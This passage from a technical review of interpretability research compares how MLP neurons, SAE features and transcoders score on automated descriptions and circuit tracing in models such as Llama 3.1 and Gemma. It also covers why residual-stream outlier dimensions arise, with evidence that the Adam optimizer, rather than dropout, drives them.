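| Llama 3.1 8B SAE on the residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |

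*Median scores from Paulo and colleagues.*

An untrained SAE's features are random directions, so the table compares neurons with both random directions and learned features. The learned features score clearly higher than the neurons in both models. Gemma's neurons score higher than the random directions by 0.07 on fuzzing and 0.05 on detection, although the ranges overlap considerably. Llama's neurons do not score higher than the random directions.

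The comparison with random directions is only rough, because an untrained SAE is not a rotation of the neurons and has its own number of directions and its own rule for how many are active at once. Paulo and colleagues don't specify whether their "neurons" are MLP neurons or residual coordinates. If they are residual coordinates, the Llama result resembles the null result in Pythia and is not evidence about MLP neurons.

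If they are MLP neurons, the result seems to conflict with the high scores that Choi and colleagues found in nearly the same model. Differences in study design could explain much of this conflict. Choi and colleagues tested descriptions mainly on the strongest activations, tried 25 descriptions for each unit, and treated positive and negative values separately. A neuron may have a clear meaning at its strongest activations but respond to many different things at lower ones.

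### Meanings outside the top activations

The most common objection to the score is that a description written and tested only on a neuron's strongest activations can score well and still be badly incomplete. This would happen with the compound-word neuron in Pythia-70M whose strongest activations were mostly on one fragment of German words.

In an example from Paulo and colleagues, an SAE feature's strongest activations suggested the concept of a buffer, as in a buffer zone or a data buffer. Examples from the full range of activations showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and to "Buffy", the television character. The broader description raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95. But broad sampling can also hide a pattern. For a feature about food, it led to a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 0.57, while the strongest activations led to one that scored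 0.89. Across all the features tested, sampling from the full range did slightly better, with a median score of 0.77 against 0.73 for the strongest activations.

Cunningham and colleagues checked their comparison by scoring only on random fragments. All the scores fell, but SAE features stayed ahead, especially in early layers. The objection therefore does more to weaken the claim that neurons are well described than the claim that learned features are better. A test that covers only one of a neuron's meanings raises scores most for neurons with several meanings.

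### Sparse units are easier to describe

An SAE feature is inactive on almost all tokens, so a description only has to identify the few on which it is active. A random direction or a residual coordinate has some value on every token, and most of that variation may be noise from other features. SAE features might score higher merely because their negative offset removes this noise.

The available checks suggest that this accounts for only a small part of the gap. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports that, in the MLP layer of Pythia-70M, SAE features kept their lead on top-and-random scoring without their offset, and that giving random directions a similar offset did not noticeably help them. But on random fragments alone, the features without their offset were nearly useless. Cunningham and colleagues limited the number of PCA and ICA directions active at once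 to the average number of active SAE features, which closed little of the gap. In Gemma, keeping 32 neurons per token instead of 256 raised Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing score for neurons by 0.03, but the larger SAE still scored 0.14 higher.

These methods are also partly intended to find sparse directions. If a network's features are rare, a direction that isolates one of them will be sparse too. Sparsity is a problem when a unit activates rarely and is easy to describe for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned.

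### High scores in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random models were similar in many settings. When they replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell to about chance.

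A likely reason is that text consists of rare, recognizable items. A random network still preserves information about which token it received, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word and a language model can describe it. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. Features from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but the average score does not show this difference.

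Heap and colleagues' result complicates Paulo and colleagues' comparison. An untrained SAE on a trained network scored barely above chance, while a trained SAE on an untrained network often scored about as well as one on a trained network. The score therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the directions were fitted to the activations. This gives learned features an advantage over neurons, and some of their lead may reflect the statistics of text rather than the network's computation. Cunningham and colleagues' scores are less exposed to this problem, because SAEs on random networks the size of Pythia-70M scored relatively low.

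Comparing neurons with random directions avoids the problem of fitting. But as with the compound-word test, separating the effect of training from that of the activation function would require repeating the comparison on an untrained model. This is possible for Pythia because EleutherAI has released its initial weights.

### Descriptions and effects on the output

A description can predict when a neuron is active without capturing what the neuron does. Bills and colleagues devised a second score for this, which Atkinson and Feucht give as

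1 − (average change in output with simulated activations) / (average change in output with the mean activation)

The numerator measures how much the subject model's predictions change when the simulator's values replace the neuron's real ones. The denominator measures the change when the neuron is fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the description captures everything about the neuron that affects the output. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

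*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) casts doubt on that substitution. It tests GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons and reports that even the most confident ones have high error rates and little or no causal efficacy. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature in Gemma that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more describable effects.

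The ranking of neurons and learned features could therefore depend on the measure. SAE features usually score higher on descriptions, but Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing the computation behind an output.

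## Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues measured how few neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose the right form of a verb. This tests what neurons contribute to an output, whereas descriptions test what activates them. A few MLP neurons should be enough if the relevant features fall on single neurons, but not if each feature is spread across thousands. Llama's developers report no dropout, so a small set would be further evidence that neuron-basis alignment doesn't require it.

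Many researchers had given up on neurons for circuit analysis. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes them as polysemantic and difficult to interpret, and uses SAE features instead. But Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons treated coordinates of the MLP output as neurons. These coordinates are entries of the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream, after the down-projection has mixed the neurons together.

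### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes are units such as neurons, and its edges are the influences of one unit on another. The same neuron at two different tokens counts as two nodes. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, so a six-token input gives about 2.75 million possible nodes.

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and let the rest of the model run as usual. They then measured m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Two ratios summarize the result:

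faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(no neurons)] / [m(full model) − m(no neurons)]

completeness = [m(everything but the circuit) − m(no neurons)] / [m(full model) − m(no neurons)]

Here "no neurons" means that every neuron stays at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose the full model scores "have" 5 points above "has", and the gap is 1 with all neurons at their averages. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 4.8, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives a gap of 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. Completeness matters because a circuit could have high faithfulness even if other neurons could do the same task without it.

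Because the attention blocks keep working throughout, a neuron circuit doesn't have to move information from the subject to the verb's position. Its size therefore understates how much of the model the task requires.

The task has four subtasks. In each, the model has to continue the start of a sentence with a verb that agrees with the subject. A counterfactual sentence changes the subject's number, and therefore the correct verb.

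| Subtask | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

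For each subtask, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 held-out pairs to test it.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

Ablating millions of nodes one at a time would take too long, so Arora and colleagues estimated each node's effect from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one activation changes, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. They ranked the nodes by estimated effect and kept the top k.

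Their first method, integrated gradients, allows for the fact that a neuron's gradient can change as its activation does. It scores a neuron in three steps:

1. Record the neuron's activation on the original sentence and on the counterfactual one. Suppose these are 3 and 1.
2. Run the original sentence again, moving the activation from 1 to 3 in ten steps, and compute the gradient of m at each step.
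3. Average the gradients and multiply by the change in activation. If the average is 0.4, the neuron's score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

This takes ten backward passes, and the result can still be inaccurate in a deep network. RelP (relevance patching), which Jafari and colleagues developed at about the same time, needs only one. During the backward pass, it treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. RelP freezes that number at its value for the current input. It also freezes the attention weights and the divisor in RMSNorm, which makes attention and normalization linear. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so RelP doesn't need to average over steps.

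The gated MLP needs one more correction because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose these numbers are 2 and 3, whose product is 6. Multiplying each by its own gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12, twice the true value. Without a correction, attribution would double each time a path went through an MLP block. RelP halves the gradient at this multiplication, which keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer.

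RelP changes only the backward pass used for ranking. Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model, so a poor approximation would worsen the circuit's scores. On a separate benchmark, where methods rank whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of neurons, RelP's average error for Llama 3.1 matched that of the best existing method.

### Circuits of about 200 neurons

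With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, and circuits of SAE features were somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits. With RelP, the neuron circuits were as small as the SAE circuits. Circuits of about 200 neurons, less than 0.01% of the nodes in a six-token input, reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on average across the four subtasks.

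Part of the apparent advantage of SAE features therefore came from the attribution method. RelP only slightly improved circuits made of SAE features on MLP outputs, and did not improve circuits made of SAE features on the residual stream. MLP neurons also outperformed MLP outputs when Arora and colleagues ranked nodes without counterfactual sentences, and when they set ablated nodes to zero instead of to their averages.

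Gemma 2 gave similar results at 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the 2-billion-parameter model, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than MLP-output circuits, and using an SAE with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 made little difference.

The comparison, if anything, favors SAEs. An SAE does not reproduce activations exactly, and Arora and colleagues included the leftover error in a circuit as a node if its score was high enough. Such a node can carry effects that none of the learned features explain. The neurons have no leftover error because together they make up the whole hidden layer.

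Circuits of the same size can differ in how easy they are to understand. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons in a 500-node circuit for the prepositional-phrase subtask. Some had clear roles, such as a neuron in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages and ranks highly at the subject. At the last word before the verb, most of the highest-ranked neurons were in late layers, and many were sensitive to the form of the coming verb. Others had less clear roles, such as a neuron in layer 30 that takes positive values on the English pronoun "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

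Knowing which neurons matter also doesn't explain how they work together. When Arora and colleagues kept only the strongest edges among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of more than 80%, which is too many for a person to read in a diagram.

The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examines models trained to have few nonzero weights and gives four lines of evidence that a pruning method produced unfaithful circuits. It warns that optimizing only for small size and good task performance can produce misleading explanations. Arora and colleagues used a different kind of model and did not optimize the circuit in the same way, so the warning may not apply. Their completeness scores are also some evidence that the circuit is faithful, since the model largely loses the ability to choose the verb without the selected neurons.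 But agreement is a narrow task with two possible answers, and one benchmark can't show that most of a language model's behaviour has such small circuits.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had traced this reasoning in one of Anthropic's Claude models using cross-layer transcoders, which replace MLP blocks with a large set of learned features. Arora and colleagues wanted to see whether they could find the same steps in Llama using ordinary neurons.

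For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons, each with an attribution of at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. Arora and colleagues then read the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had generated and picked 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, which matched the categories in the Claude study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

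To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's most likely answer, usually in the way the group's label suggested. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the most likely answer.

The labels are only approximate. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The groups also leave out 234 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues chose the factor for each group after trying a range. Factors such as −4 push neurons far outside their usual values, and the experiment doesn't include equally strong changes to random groups for comparison. It shows that some neurons have the expected effect,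 but not that the six groups account for the answer.

The result for a single neuron is more convincing. The "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution is in layer 23, and its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues rescaled it by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions in their dataset. In most cases, this change alone could flip the model's answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". We would expect such a consistent effect if this axis carried out a step of the model's reasoning. The evidence for alignment would be stronger if random directions in the same layer had failed the same test.

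Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. They considered these neurons uninformative about any particular task. Removing them makes the circuits easier to read but may discard much of what drives the output. Seven of the 12 appear in the results of another case study, on how the model infers a user's gender. Six of those have average attributions of about 6% to 14%, among the highest listed, and none has a description. So a neuron with a large causal effect may not represent a recognizable feature.

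### Neurons for addition

Arithmetic is a cleaner test because every sum is easy to label. Arora and colleagues gave Llama all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a neuron's attribution is higher on a random problem whose answer ends in the chosen digit than on a random problem whose answer doesn't. A value of 0.5 means no relationship, and values near 0 or 1 mean a nearly perfect one.

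For each of the ten possible last digits of a sum, at least one neuron had an AUROC above 0.9. A neuron in layer 21 reached 0.999 for sums that end in 1. Its automatic description covers only its response to "and" before lists, so a search based on descriptions would have missed its role in arithmetic.

The best of many thousands of neurons might score well by chance. To check this, Arora and colleagues repeated the search with remainders after division by numbers from 2 to 9. They found almost nothing except one neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, which make sense because 2 and 5 divide 10. This is a good control for false discoveries, but it tests the labels, not the choice of axes.

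In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht and colleagues identified an even smaller set of neurons in the same base model, 28 in layer 18 that take part in addition. They first learned which part of the layer's output carries the information needed for the answer, then selected the neurons that write mostly to that part. The model also uses subsets of these 28 neurons for questions about hours, months and weekdays, such as which month comes a given number of months after another.

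Keeping the 28 neurons and zeroing all other MLP neurons in the layer reduced accuracy on addition only from 95% to 86%. The additional errors were mostly on larger numbers, which suggests that the set is missing some neurons. Zeroing the 28 instead reduced accuracy to 24%.

The selected neurons can be roughly compared with random directions. A random direction would have about √(16/4,096), or 6%, of its length in the 16 learned dimensions of the 4,096-dimensional output. Even the best of 14,336 random directions would fall far short of the 40% that Feucht and colleagues required, so the output weights of these neurons are much more concentrated in the learned dimensions than chance would allow. Some concentration is expected, because the learned dimensions come from the outputs of the same neurons. But if thousands of neurons had each contributed a little to addition, none would have needed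 output weights this concentrated.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that a gradient score that takes little compute recovered 17 of the 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons. The paper's proposal that small groups of neurons control many other behaviours too is still a hypothesis.

The results were different for more open-ended relations. Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the opposites of six words in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons whose attribution depended on the language and tens whose attribution depended on the word or its category, such as temperature, but no single neuron for the relation "opposite of". The count of language neurons may be too high, because a neuron that responds to one French word in the question would separate the French prompts as well as a neuron for French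 in general.

### Neurons compared with transcoders

The most direct follow-up is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which supports the use of neurons in circuits but identifies where they do worse. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Each feature therefore has input and output weights, like a neuron.

Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. The paper counts a feature as a match if its input and output weights both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. At a threshold of 0.6, matching features made up 59% to 65% of feature activations about two thirds of the way through Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7, they averaged 34% over the second half of the model for the one Llama 3.1 transcoder tested. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but random directions in 4,096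 dimensions would almost never match this closely.

For example, the wider of two published transcoders for layer 18 had 87 features that wrote to the part of the output used for addition, and 63 of them closely matched a neuron's output weights. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy on addition to 31%, while removing only the 24 without a close match had no noticeable effect.

Some of this overlap follows from how an MLP works. An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so copying the neurons is an obvious way to imitate it. But a transcoder can use only a few features per token, and copying single neurons would be a poor use of those few features if each neuron mixed many features at the activations that matter most.

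Neurons work well as replacements for whole MLP blocks only after their output is adjusted. When the researchers kept only the most active neurons at each token in Gemma 3 4B, the result was further from the block's true output than a constant average would have been. After they trained a linear map to correct the output of the neurons they kept, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, although the transcoders still reproduced the block's output more accurately. In the circuits, Google's published transcoders for Gemma 3 accounted for more of the computation than neurons did when both used 10 to 100 units per token, but transcoders that the researchers trained themselves did not.

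Neurons were clearly worse than transcoder features at representing short phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the neuron and the transcoder feature in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated each one most. The phrase appeared for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. This agrees with the compound-word results in Pythia. In most models' circuits, features that match neurons were also much less common in early layers than in late ones.

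Even in later layers, a neuron can have more than one role. The paper found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but less so across their full range. This is consistent with Avrahamy and colleagues' finding of several directions in the weights of single neurons. A neuron in a small circuit can therefore do one thing on the task being studied and something else on other text.

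### MLP activations, MLP outputs and dropout

The most useful result for understanding what causes alignment is the difference in size between circuits of MLP neurons and circuits of MLP outputs. Both kinds of circuit come from the same model, so they share training data and a random seed. The neurons and outputs are also closely related, because each output coordinate is a weighted sum of all 14,336 neurons in the layer.

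If the relevant features lie on neurons, output circuits have to be large because each neuron writes to all 4,096 output coordinates. If a neuron's output weights resemble draws from a normal distribution, the largest 500 account for only about half of their squared length. A circuit can therefore include the neuron as a single node, but it needs many hundreds of output coordinates to keep most of the neuron's effect. The size ratio between whole circuits is smaller than for a single neuron because several neurons can share those coordinates.

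Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on the neurons but not on the outputs. Dropout is unlikely to explain it, because sublayer-output dropout would have acted on the MLP outputs, where circuits are large, and Llama's developers report no dropout. One would expect this pattern if the activation function and the gate, rather than dropout, caused features to align with neurons.

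However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the nonlinearity, because neurons and output coordinates also differ in other ways. Each layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates, so the search has more neurons to choose from. The highest-ranked output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-ranked neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

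Using RelP to trace circuits over randomly rotated activations in each layer would remove both differences. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include this control. The output coordinates are a partial substitute because they are also mixtures of neurons, but the mixture weights are learned, and there are fewer output coordinates than neurons.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) includes a control of this general kind for MLPs trained on simpler data. It randomizes the direction of each neuron's weights within each part of the input while keeping their lengths. At most 0.000025% of active neurons then met the threshold for specialization, far fewer than in the trained networks. The specialization in those networks was therefore learned, not merely a result of how much weight each neuron gave to each part of the input. This has not been tested for Llama's circuits.

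Llama 3.1 also has no counterpart trained with dropout. Results from Llama therefore cannot rule out that sublayer-output dropout might shrink circuits of MLP outputs by favouring their coordinates, or change neuron circuits through its effect on the weights. GPT-2 and OPT were trained with dropout, but neither has a gated MLP, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may help a model pack in more features while keeping its activations sparse. Repeating the agreement task on GPT-2 and Pythia would avoid the difference in gating, but those two models still differ in training data and position encodings.

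## Outlier dimensions in the residual stream and the Adam optimizer

The activation function could explain alignment with MLP neurons at any dropout rate, but it could not explain structure on residual coordinates, because it isn't applied to them. Sublayer-output dropout is. The most conspicuous such structure is the outlier dimension, a residual coordinate whose values are far larger than the others' on many inputs. If outlier dimensions require dropout, models trained without it should have none.

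### Outlier dimensions in three model families

Dettmers et al. (2022) studied outlier dimensions in *LLM.int8()* because these dimensions interfere with compression. A common way to save memory is to store each activation as an integer from −127 to 127, scaled so that the largest activation fits. If the largest is 60, each step is worth 60/127 ≈ 0.47. Activations between −3.5 and 3.5 are then rounded to only 15 levels, which loses much of their information.

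Dettmers and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. They chose 6 because compression stopped harming the model once they stored coordinates with larger values at higher precision. They set the two percentages to pick out a single dimension in a small model, so the counts depend partly on that choice.

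| Model | Parameters | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 1 | 25% | 6% | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2 | 41% | 35% | 0.1 |
| fairseq | 125 million | 2 | 25% | 22% | 0.1 |
| fairseq | 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% | 0.1 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 6 | 62% | 28% | uncertain |
| fairseq | 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% | 0.1 |
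| fairseq | 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% | 0.1 |

*Seven of the ten models that Dettmers and colleagues measured.*

Seven outlier dimensions are a tiny share of the largest model's 5,120 residual coordinates, but their values are extreme. The most common outlier in that model has a median of −58, while ordinary coordinates usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. The network also depends on them. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero increased perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by 600–1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for seven random coordinates.

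Dettmers and colleagues report that outliers suddenly spread to every layer between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. But the smaller model is GPT-J and the larger is a fairseq model, so they differ in family as well as size. When they plotted the outliers against perplexity instead of size, the increase was gradual.

The fairseq models, named after Meta's training software, come from *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021), which reports a dropout rate of 0.1. One ordinary model in the series, with 355 million parameters, was trained without dropout, but Dettmers and colleagues did not measure it. EleutherAI's GPT-J might have been trained without dropout, but its rate is uncertain. Every model they measured with a known rate therefore used dropout, so these results alone can't rule out dropout as the cause.

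*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) measured Pythia's residual stream at different points in training and found that outlier dimensions emerge there too. Pythia was trained without dropout, so outlier dimensions don't require it.

### Kurtosis and a single large coordinate

A count of outlier dimensions depends on an arbitrary threshold, so most work on their cause uses kurtosis instead. For one token's residual vector x, with d coordinates and mean μ, it is

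kurtosis = [(1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)⁴] / [(1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)²]²

Suppose we draw 1,000 coordinates from a normal distribution with variance 1. Their squares sum to about 1,000 and their fourth powers to about 3,000, so the kurtosis is about 3. If we set one coordinate to 20, it adds 400 to the sum of squares and 160,000 to the sum of fourth powers. The mean square is then about 1.4 and the mean fourth power about 163, so the kurtosis rises to 163/1.4² ≈ 83.

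A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates, typically contributing 20/√1,000 ≈ 0.6 to each, so the kurtosis returns to about 3.

Kurtosis is much less sensitive to moderate values than to extreme ones. Setting one of the 1,000 coordinates to 3 instead of 20 gives a kurtosis of about 3.03. The slight alignment of labelled features that de Varda and colleagues found could easily exist in a model whose kurtosis is close to 3.

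Kurtosis values from different papers are not always comparable. Some papers report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. He and colleagues compute each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens, then divide the mean of these values' fourth powers by the square of the mean of their squares. This measure is 1 if all coordinates are equally large, and about 82 if one coordinate in 1,000 is 20 times as large as the rest.

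### Training with rotated coordinates

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic ran experiments to investigate why outliers lie on coordinate axes despite the residual stream's rotational symmetry. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded a magnitude of 6 at least once in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. These counts are higher than those of Dettmers and colleagues at least partly because a coordinate needed only one large value to be counted.

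They first suspected LayerNorm. They replaced it with a version that has one gain for the whole vector and doesn't subtract the mean. The new model performed as well as the original, and its kurtosis was about as high or higher, so the axis-dependent parts of LayerNorm were not the cause.

The next possible explanation was limited numerical precision. Computers lose digits when they add a small number to a much larger one, so a network might benefit from keeping large quantities on separate coordinates. Rotating the trained network's matrices barely changed the loss, which ruled out this benefit when the model runs, but precision could still matter during training.

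To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In the shared-rotation model, every block applied the same rotation to its input from the stream and the inverse rotation to its output before adding it back. All the blocks therefore worked in one coordinate system while the stream used another. In the independent-rotations model, every input and every output had its own rotation, so the blocks had no common coordinate system.

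Both models learned about as well as the original, and both had a residual-stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the shared-rotation model, the extreme values reappeared once the vectors were back in the blocks' coordinates, where the kurtosis was about as high as in the original model. In the independent-rotations model, the vectors entering the blocks showed only a small effect, mostly in early layers.

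The extreme values thus follow the coordinates in which the blocks' weights are stored, and they become large only when many blocks share those coordinates. We would expect this if the Adam optimizer were the cause, because Adam scales its updates separately for each stored weight. Elhage and colleagues reached that explanation by elimination and did not train a model with a different optimizer. They consider the case against numerical precision as the cause strong but not conclusive.

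The write-up doesn't test dropout or state whether the models used it. If dropout acted on block outputs before the rotation, it acted in the same coordinates as Adam, so either could explain the shared-rotation result. If it acted after the rotation, the kurtosis of 3 in the stream would be evidence against dropout as the cause.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Training repeatedly adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight i: m_i, the average of its recent gradients, and v_i, the average of their squares. It then changes the weight by

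−η m_i / (√v_i + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division by √v_i is what makes Adam depend on the axes. A network with two weights is enough to show this, using the first training step, when m_i is the gradient and √v_i is its absolute value. Leaving out the sign and the learning rate:

1. Suppose the gradient is (10, 1). SGD's step is (10, 1). Adam divides each entry by its own size, so its step is (1, 1).
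2. Now describe the same network in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. The gradient becomes (6.4, 7.8). SGD's step is also (6.4, 7.8), while Adam's is again (1, 1).
3. Rotate both steps back to the original coordinates. SGD's step is (10, 1), as before. Adam's is (1.4, 0), which points in a different direction from its step without the rotation.

This difference determines whether training can give the residual stream special axes. Initial weights are usually drawn from a normal distribution, which rotation doesn't change. Under SGD, rotating the initial weights rotates every later step in the same way, so a trained network is exactly as likely as any rotated copy of it. The network may still develop a direction with very large values, but that direction is no more likely to lie on an axis than anywhere else. Momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of gradients,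 does not change this.

The argument assumes that nothing else in training depends on the axes. Learned gains for each coordinate and dropout on sublayer outputs would both violate that assumption, so a model trained with such dropout could develop special axes even under SGD.

The argument also doesn't explain why Adam produces a few huge coordinates rather than a milder pattern. One possible reason is that Adam's step size depends on how consistent a gradient is, not how large. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 moves as fast as one whose gradient is always 1, while under SGD it would move 1,000 times more slowly. A weak but persistent push towards larger values on one coordinate could therefore add up over training.

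Two observations fit this idea. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest weights in Adam-trained models act on the outlier dimensions, so Adam must have moved these weights further than others. Bobby He and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduce outliers. Changing a value x by Δ changes its square by 2xΔ + Δ², and the Δ² term matters only when steps are large. In their analysis, higher-order terms like this one account for most of the growth in kurtosis. There is still no full explanation of how Adam selects particular coordinates.

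### Adam compared with SGD

Two researchers tested the optimizer's effect directly by training the same 12-million-parameter transformer with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. They trained it on simple children's stories and posted the results online. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 by the end of training with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why such comparisons use small models.

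Kaul and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, trained on web text. They used a normalization with a single gain, as Elhage and colleagues had. They also replaced the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, with softmax-1. The usual softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. Softmax-1 allows the weights to add up to less than 1.

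| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

*Kaul and colleagues trained the SGD models for eight times as many steps as the others.*

Like Adam, RMSProp divides by the root of the averaged squared gradients, but it divides the current gradient instead of the running average m_i. Kurtosis is high in models trained with RMSProp and low in those trained using SGD with momentum, which suggests that the division contributes more to high kurtosis than the averaging of gradients does.

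Poor training can't explain why SGD produces fewer outliers than Adam. Dettmers and colleagues did find more outlier dimensions in models with lower perplexity, and plain SGD did much worse than Adam here. But SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam and still had a kurtosis of only 5, and in the 12-million-parameter experiment, the two models had the same loss.

### Running Adam in other coordinates

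SGD differs from Adam in many ways besides its treatment of the axes, so a more specific test keeps Adam's scaling but applies it in rotated coordinates. Kaul and colleagues devised OrthoAdam for this purpose. It assigns a fixed random rotation to each set of weights. At every step it rotates the gradient, computes Adam's averages and update there, and rotates the update back.

OrthoAdam still favours some axes, but they are random and differ from one weight matrix to the next, much as in the independent-rotations model. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0 and perplexity hardly changed. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together reduced kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 on tokens after the first.

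However, OrthoAdam did not work in every setting. In the 130-million-parameter model, switching back to ordinary softmax raised the kurtosis to 323, and using a separate normalization gain for each coordinate raised it to 381. In a small Llama-style model, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis on later tokens at about 170, but adding softmax-1 lowered it to 6.9.

The result with separate gains is unsurprising because the gains depend on the axes. The result with the ordinary softmax is more puzzling because the softmax encourages extreme values on the first token but does not favour one residual coordinate over another. Some other part of the training must have favoured particular coordinates. Sublayer-output dropout could be responsible if the models used it, but the paper's main text gives no dropout rate.

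He et al. tested optimizers that learn which rotation of the coordinates to use. One of these, SOAP, runs Adam in coordinates chosen using estimates from Shampoo, an older optimizer, of how the gradients of different weights vary together. In models of about 130 million parameters trained on program code, SOAP produced much smaller outliers than AdamW, the usual variant of Adam. So did AdaFactor, another optimizer that scales each weight separately, when it ran in Shampoo's coordinates instead of its usual ones.

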